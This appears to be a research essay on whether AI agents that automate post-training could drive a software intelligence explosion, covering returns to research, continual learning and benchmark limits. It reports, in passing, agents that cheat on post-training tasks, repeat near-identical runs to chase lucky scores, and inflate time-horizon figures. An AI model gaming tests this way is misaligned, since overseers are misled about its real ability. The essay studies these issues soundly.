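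In July 2026 OpenAI said that Sol had also done some of this work by post-training Luna, a smaller model in the same family. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the short prompt, in which OpenAI asked Sol to find the right training settings, choose GPUs, start the run and check that it was working. Jason Liu of OpenAI later said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol mainly had to adapt them. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two senior researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

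That is a useful saving, but it is well short of a model designing its successor, because Luna is a smaller relative and people had already worked out most of the recipe. The case is still a good example of the methods channel, because the recipe passed from one model to the next as files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's own collection of AI research tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%.

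### Experience in the scaffold and in the weights

Two projects with several authors in common tried different ways to give agents experience of post-training. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) added instructions based on human practice to the agent's scaffold. The agent must inspect its data, try a small run before a large one, look at examples of failure and log every attempt. This raised GPT-5.4's average on *PostTrainBench* from 23.2% to 26.9% without changing the model's weights.

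The log mattered even within ten hours. When Yu and colleagues removed the logging and planning instructions, the score on one of the four models fell from 32.6% to 24.1%. The agent also moved from training to evaluation 30 times instead of 111, and it lost track of which version it should test. A lab would therefore need good notes during a project as well as between model generations.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, put the experience into the weights instead. The method has four steps:

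1. Software turns datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 post-training tasks.
2. Leading models attempt the tasks, with extra guidance on how to avoid common mistakes.
3. Filters remove attempts that show bad habits, cheat or fail to improve the model.
4. The researchers train a smaller agent on the remaining 324 sessions.

Training raised the benchmark score of one agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 13.1% to 30.0%. The agent improved the model it was given in 26 of 28 cases, up from 11 before training. It also slightly outscored GLM-5.2, a much larger model that was stronger than the models whose attempts the agent had learned from.

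This is the most direct evidence for the experience channel. Gao and colleagues tested the agent without the extra guidance that had helped produce the records, so the agent must have absorbed some of the guidance's benefit. But Qwen was a weak model learning from stronger ones. In an AI lab, the next model would usually start stronger than the model that made the records, and might have less to learn from them. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not have the trained agent train an improved successor.

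### What records can fail to teach

Research records include many bad attempts. Gao and colleagues sampled 100 attempts by leading models using the ordinary scaffold and found only 42 worth keeping. In 23 of the 100, the agent had set up the training wrongly, so the finished model did not stop writing when it should have. The extra guidance raised the share worth keeping to 56%.

Filtering the training records made a large difference. On a shorter version of the benchmark, where 0 matches the untrained model and 100 the official one, the agent scored 53.3 when the records were checked for both behaviour and results, 30.7 when they were checked only for behaviour, and 26.1 when they were checked only for results. A good score can come from bad practice, as when the agents in Epoch AI's test repeated nearly identical runs in search of a lucky one. A company that kept every high-scoring record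 could teach the next model the same practice.

Gao and colleagues' collection included many difficult mathematical tasks, but the leading models rarely made progress on them, so the filters removed almost all of those records. The trained agent remained weak at improving models on competition mathematics. A model trained only on its predecessor's successes will tend to learn least about the problems its predecessor found hardest. A company could also keep well-explained failures, but somebody would have to check the explanations.

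Lessons from one company's projects may also be too narrow. Gao and colleagues trained and tested their agents on similar kinds of task, so their results are weak evidence about longer or less defined research. Local knowledge goes out of date, too. If the company replaces its training software, an engineer can delete the old instructions from the notes in seconds, but a model that learned them in its weights may keep following them until the company retrains it. Whether a lesson belongs in the notes or the weights therefore depends on how long it is likely to remain true.

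Faster research does not remove all the delays in training. An agent may write the training code in an afternoon, but the speed of the chips still limits how quickly the run finishes, and those chips can't run other experiments in the meantime. Testing the model before release takes more time. Before GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI held a limited preview, worked with outside experts and used about 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards.

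### A deliberate wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei suggests slowing the loop through legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One reason to want such a delay is that faster AI progress could outpace the ability to assess risks and develop safety measures, as AISI's primer warns.

The effect would depend on what the company did during the wait. In the earlier example, suppose each new model counts as much stronger and the wait begins when it is ready for release. If the older model kept working and the company kept to its four-month schedule, the newest knowledge in the working model's weights would be seven to eight months old on average, instead of five. If the company delayed the next model until the new one could help, generations would be six or seven months apart and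 the average age would be 8 to 9.5 months. The company would also produce about two generations a year instead of three.

In either case, agents would have to rely on notes for longer. The older model could keep finding better methods during the wait, but the lab would miss the extra progress the stronger model might have made.

A rule like this also needs a way to decide which models are "much stronger". Time horizons, an obvious candidate, can give very different answers depending on how cheating is counted. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. That would make Sol's time horizon anywhere from no longer than that of Opus 4.6, released months earlier, to more than twenty times as long.

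## Does a software intelligence explosion require agents that learn on the job?

In 1965, I. J. Good published an argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

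*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats an intelligence explosion as a feedback process in technology as a whole, which can involve many AI systems, people and computers. No single program has to rewrite itself. A series of frozen models could therefore produce an explosion in principle, if each one made it easier to build a better successor. But the machine Good defined surpasses people at everything, which includes learning from experience. A real AI system might be much better than people at designing experiments and much worse at learning from them over months. Good's argument doesn't settle whether such a system would be enough for an explosion.

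"Unquestionably" was also too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that there may be no explosion if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises quickly enough.

### Many researchers on the same chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from full automation, with an AI system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They then suppose the company gets no more chips. It would already have enough to run many copies of the system, which they expect to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. AI research would speed up sharply at that point.

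Whether software progress then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. With better software, AI models can do more research on the same chips, because the chips can run more copies or more capable models. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary lab that makes progress by writing papers. It begins with one AI researcher, which writes a paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before,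 and an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, because progress would slow as the software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### The condition on r

The *returns to software research*, or *r*, measure which effect is stronger. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson also count a new capability as a doubling if it increases the AI's research output as much as doubling its efficiency would.

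The time that each doubling takes follows from this definition:

1. One doubling of software requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research, so it multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Since the total grows by the same factor each time, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last.
3. The software is now twice as good, so the automated researchers do twice as much research per month.

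Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 1.2, the ratio is 2^(−0.17), or 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.8, the ratio is 2^0.25, or 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer. The table shows the effect for a lab whose first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings improve its software about a thousandfold.

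| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

An explosion requires *r* to be greater than 1. Below that, progress eventually slows, but it can be fast at first. With *r* at 0.8, the lab's software would improve more than 64-fold in the first year.

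In the formula, ten researchers working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work, which would bring both the explosion and the fizzle closer to steady growth. Eth and Davidson expect duplication to matter less for AI researchers than for people, because AI copies can share databases and are easier to coordinate.

### Estimates of r

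Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson cited a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures exclude some sources of progress, such as better scaffolds and new capabilities, so Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4.

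Later estimates have been closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also from 2025, with a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The paper's own estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It is based mainly on how fast the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing. Both ranges include values that imply a fast explosion and values that imply a clear fizzle.

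In 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter questioned the data behind such estimates. Researchers usually measure software progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Several estimates of *r* assume that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. The best guess in the newsletter is that it falls to a tenth, with a plausible range of a half to a fiftieth. At a tenth, efficiency would double 3.3 times a year instead of 1.6, which would roughly double *r*.

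But some of the measured progress may not come from new discoveries. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments the newsletter describes, compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the transformer needed about a sixth of the computing power to reach the same quality, and in runs 30 times larger, it needed a twenty-sixth. The transformer is therefore a *scale-dependent innovation*, meaning that its benefit grows with the size of the training run. If the trend continues to the size of recent frontier models, modern methods are more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. Software could therefore seem to improve even in a year when companies discovered nothing and only trained larger models.

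This matters because a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If half of the measured progress came from larger training runs, a measured *r* of 1.2 would mean a true *r* of 0.6, and each doubling would take 59% longer than the last. Forethought published Eth and Davidson's report and is generally optimistic that an explosion could overcome data shortages, but it accepts that such a halving "could very plausibly block" one.

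The two corrections work in opposite directions and could be about the same size. The newsletter's author now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. The evidence on scale is also weak, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from training runs at least 100,000 times smaller than frontier runs.

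Better training data is the other likely source of the measured gains. Companies have replaced much of their raw web text with filtered, expert-written or AI-generated material. This would explain why models kept improving during a recent year in which training runs grew little. It would also make an explosion more plausible, since automated researchers might be able to keep improving data without more chips. Forethought expects improving data to become harder once AI systems surpass human experts, because companies will no longer be able to get better data just by paying people to demonstrate their skills. But it would be surprised if problems with data made an explosion take more than twice as long.

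### Where learning on the job comes in

The formula for doubling times relates software to the amount of research done, regardless of who does it or how they became good at it. It has no term for learning on the job, so a series of frozen models contributes as much as a single model that updates itself, provided they do the same research.

Learning on the job matters most if full automation is impossible without it, because Eth and Davidson's argument assumes full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that research could keep accelerating without full automation if the share of tasks that only people can do shrank fast enough. It estimates from METR's time horizons that AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. In simulations covering the uncertainty in the data, the human share shrank fast enough 85% of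 the time. Efficiency also improved fast enough in only 49% of the simulations, and an explosion requires both.

The 60% figure assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. METR's self-contained tasks can't show whether some work requires months of experience on a project. If it does, and frozen models can't make up for that experience, the human share would shrink until only this work was left and then stop shrinking. The essay's model implies a ceiling on how much research could speed up:

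highest speed-up = (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where *h* is the share of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and with 5% of tasks left to people the ceiling is 20 times. With the essay's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 2,000 times. Real gains would be far smaller, since the ceiling assumes unlimited AI labour and the model leaves out experiment compute. A permanent need for human learning would therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration, but research could become very fast before reaching the limit.

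The feedback currently appears too weak to sustain itself, with people still doing much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that it would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%. On these figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but research would need to become twice as productive. The estimate is rough, but the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

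Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run. Even if agents cut one process's use to zero, the run would still need half the original computing power, and further progress would depend on the other process. Agents that do not learn on the job are best at improving things they can test quickly and automatically, such as the speed of code, so their early successes could produce a temporary speedup like this.

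### Slower copies and slow training

If frozen models can do every part of AI research, but each copy always does half as much as an agent that learns, every doubling takes twice as long. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling still takes only 89% as long as the one before, so the explosion still happens, but more slowly.

A growing handicap would be more serious. Frozen models might fall further behind as research moves away from the ideas in their training data, which is roughly what Byrnes's argument about new concepts predicts. If the research done by each copy falls by a fraction *x* with every doubling of software, then

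time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r* − 1) / (1 − *x*).

A loss of 11% per doubling is enough to cancel the acceleration if *r* is 1.2, rising to 37% if *r* is 3. Forethought argues that the handicap would stay about the same, since every new approach to AI would start without textbooks and examples. That seems reasonable if each new approach is about as hard to learn as the last, but less so if each builds on several others that the models only partly understand. Nobody has measured how the handicap changes.

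Eth and Davidson consider training time one of the two main obstacles to an explosion, along with the computing power for experiments. Suppose the first doubling takes four months of research, and this falls by 11% each time, but training and testing the new model always takes another two months. After ten more doublings, a doubling would take 3.3 months instead of six, and it could never take less than two. Progress would then approach steady growth instead of exploding. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms should shorten training runs as well. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that each new system may take more resources to check than the last, and that a large gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

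Learning on the job would remove only part of this delay. An agent could learn from a project without waiting for the next model, but a new network design would still need a full training run. Some improvements don't require new weights. For example, if a frozen model writes faster code for running itself, the company can run more copies of it the same day.

### Could frozen models invent continual learning?

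If learning on the job turns out to be important, frozen models might invent a way to do it. Forethought makes a similar argument about data. Today's models need far more examples than people do, so critics say that AI companies would have to collect millions of examples of every job. Forethought replies that automated researchers would develop a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It suggests several approaches, including better training algorithms, AI-generated practice data, and a form of in-context learning that stores the model's internal states instead of words.

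A system can invent an ability that it lacks, just as people who couldn't fly designed aircraft. The argument is circular only if inventing the method is itself one of the tasks that require learning on the job. Forethought's argument doesn't rule this out. It assumes the explosion begins when a company's AI systems could make about as much progress without people as its people could make without modern AI. Someone who believes that models can't reach that point without learning on the job has no reason to accept the rest of the argument. Forethought itself says that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

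Some of the search would suit frozen agents. Tests such as *Continual Learning Bench* already measure how much agents gain from experience, so frozen agents could try hundreds of variations on known methods, such as context distillation, and keep the best. Methods meant to support learning over months would be harder to test. A short test might favour methods that work only for short periods, just as the ten-minute searches favoured training programs that fell behind within an hour.

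The closest existing test is discouraging. SDPO is itself a way for a model to learn from its mistakes, and agents working alone fell far short of it. But the test covered one method and a few agents, and they could have failed for reasons other than frozen weights.

Frozen models can also work with human researchers, who do learn on the job. Many researchers are already working on continual learning with help from AI agents. A need for learning on the job would rule out an explosion only if people and frozen models together could not solve continual learning. It is therefore more likely to delay an explosion, though nobody knows for how long.

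### Good at AI research, and at what else?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm if they found one. They would need to test it on a varied set of real problems, which Reed thinks a lab cut off from the rest of the economy would lack. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI system to keep raising its test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are meant to measure. As an example, he cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

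Reed mainly argues that an AI system that excels at AI research would not quickly become good at everything else. He argues that skills require practice, and that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes (GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a start-up). An algorithm that learns from very few examples doesn't help if there are none. Reed also doubts that simulations could supply the missing examples, because a company can't simulate what customers want before they have shown it by their choices.

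Reed makes an exception for programming, where the work itself is text and an AI company is its own customer. AI research is similar in both respects. A lab that wants an algorithm for learning to do AI research can test it on as many of its own projects as it likes. Reed's argument therefore does little to rule out an explosion in the ability to do AI research, though the obstacle he describes might limit the effects elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* formalizes this distinction. In its model, only the "narrow" capabilities that improve AI software affect whether progress accelerates, and the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy could lag behind.

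Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained models do. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm, mastered both games from practice. A lab could develop an algorithm on mathematics and code, then check whether it also worked on computer games, accounting software and old government IT systems. Success on such different tasks would be good evidence that the algorithm was general, but weaker evidence about work where the results take months to appear or depend on winning people's trust.

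The two sides agree that AI would need real-world experience to do most jobs. Forethought thinks companies could collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI could automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of an explosion, although it acknowledges that some companies might refuse to share their data. Reed expects the process to be slow and expensive, and expects AI companies to have to put their models to work throughout the economy. In either case, learning on the job may matter less for starting an explosion in AI research than for extending its results to other work.

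### What follows in each case

The table assumes that *r* would be above 1 for agents that can learn on the job, and that a shortage of computing power does not stop progress first. If either assumption is wrong, there is no software intelligence explosion in any of these cases.

| Role of learning on the job | What would make this true | What follows for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Training, notes and new model generations let frozen models do every research task as well as agents that learn | Frozen models can start and sustain one |
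| Helpful, with a constant advantage | Frozen models can do every task, but each copy always does less research | Every doubling takes longer, but doublings still get shorter |
| Helpful, with a growing advantage | Frozen models fall further behind as research moves away from their training data | Progress fizzles if the gap grows fast enough, at 11% per doubling when *r* is 1.2 |
| Necessary, and the method is within reach | Some research tasks require it, but people and frozen models can work out how to provide it | None until they succeed, though frozen models may bring that date forward |
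| Necessary, and the method stays out of reach | Some research tasks always need people | Research may become much faster, but the human share eventually limits it |
| Necessary only outside AI research | Frozen models can automate AI research, but other work requires practice in the real world | AI research can accelerate by itself, while other abilities improve more slowly |
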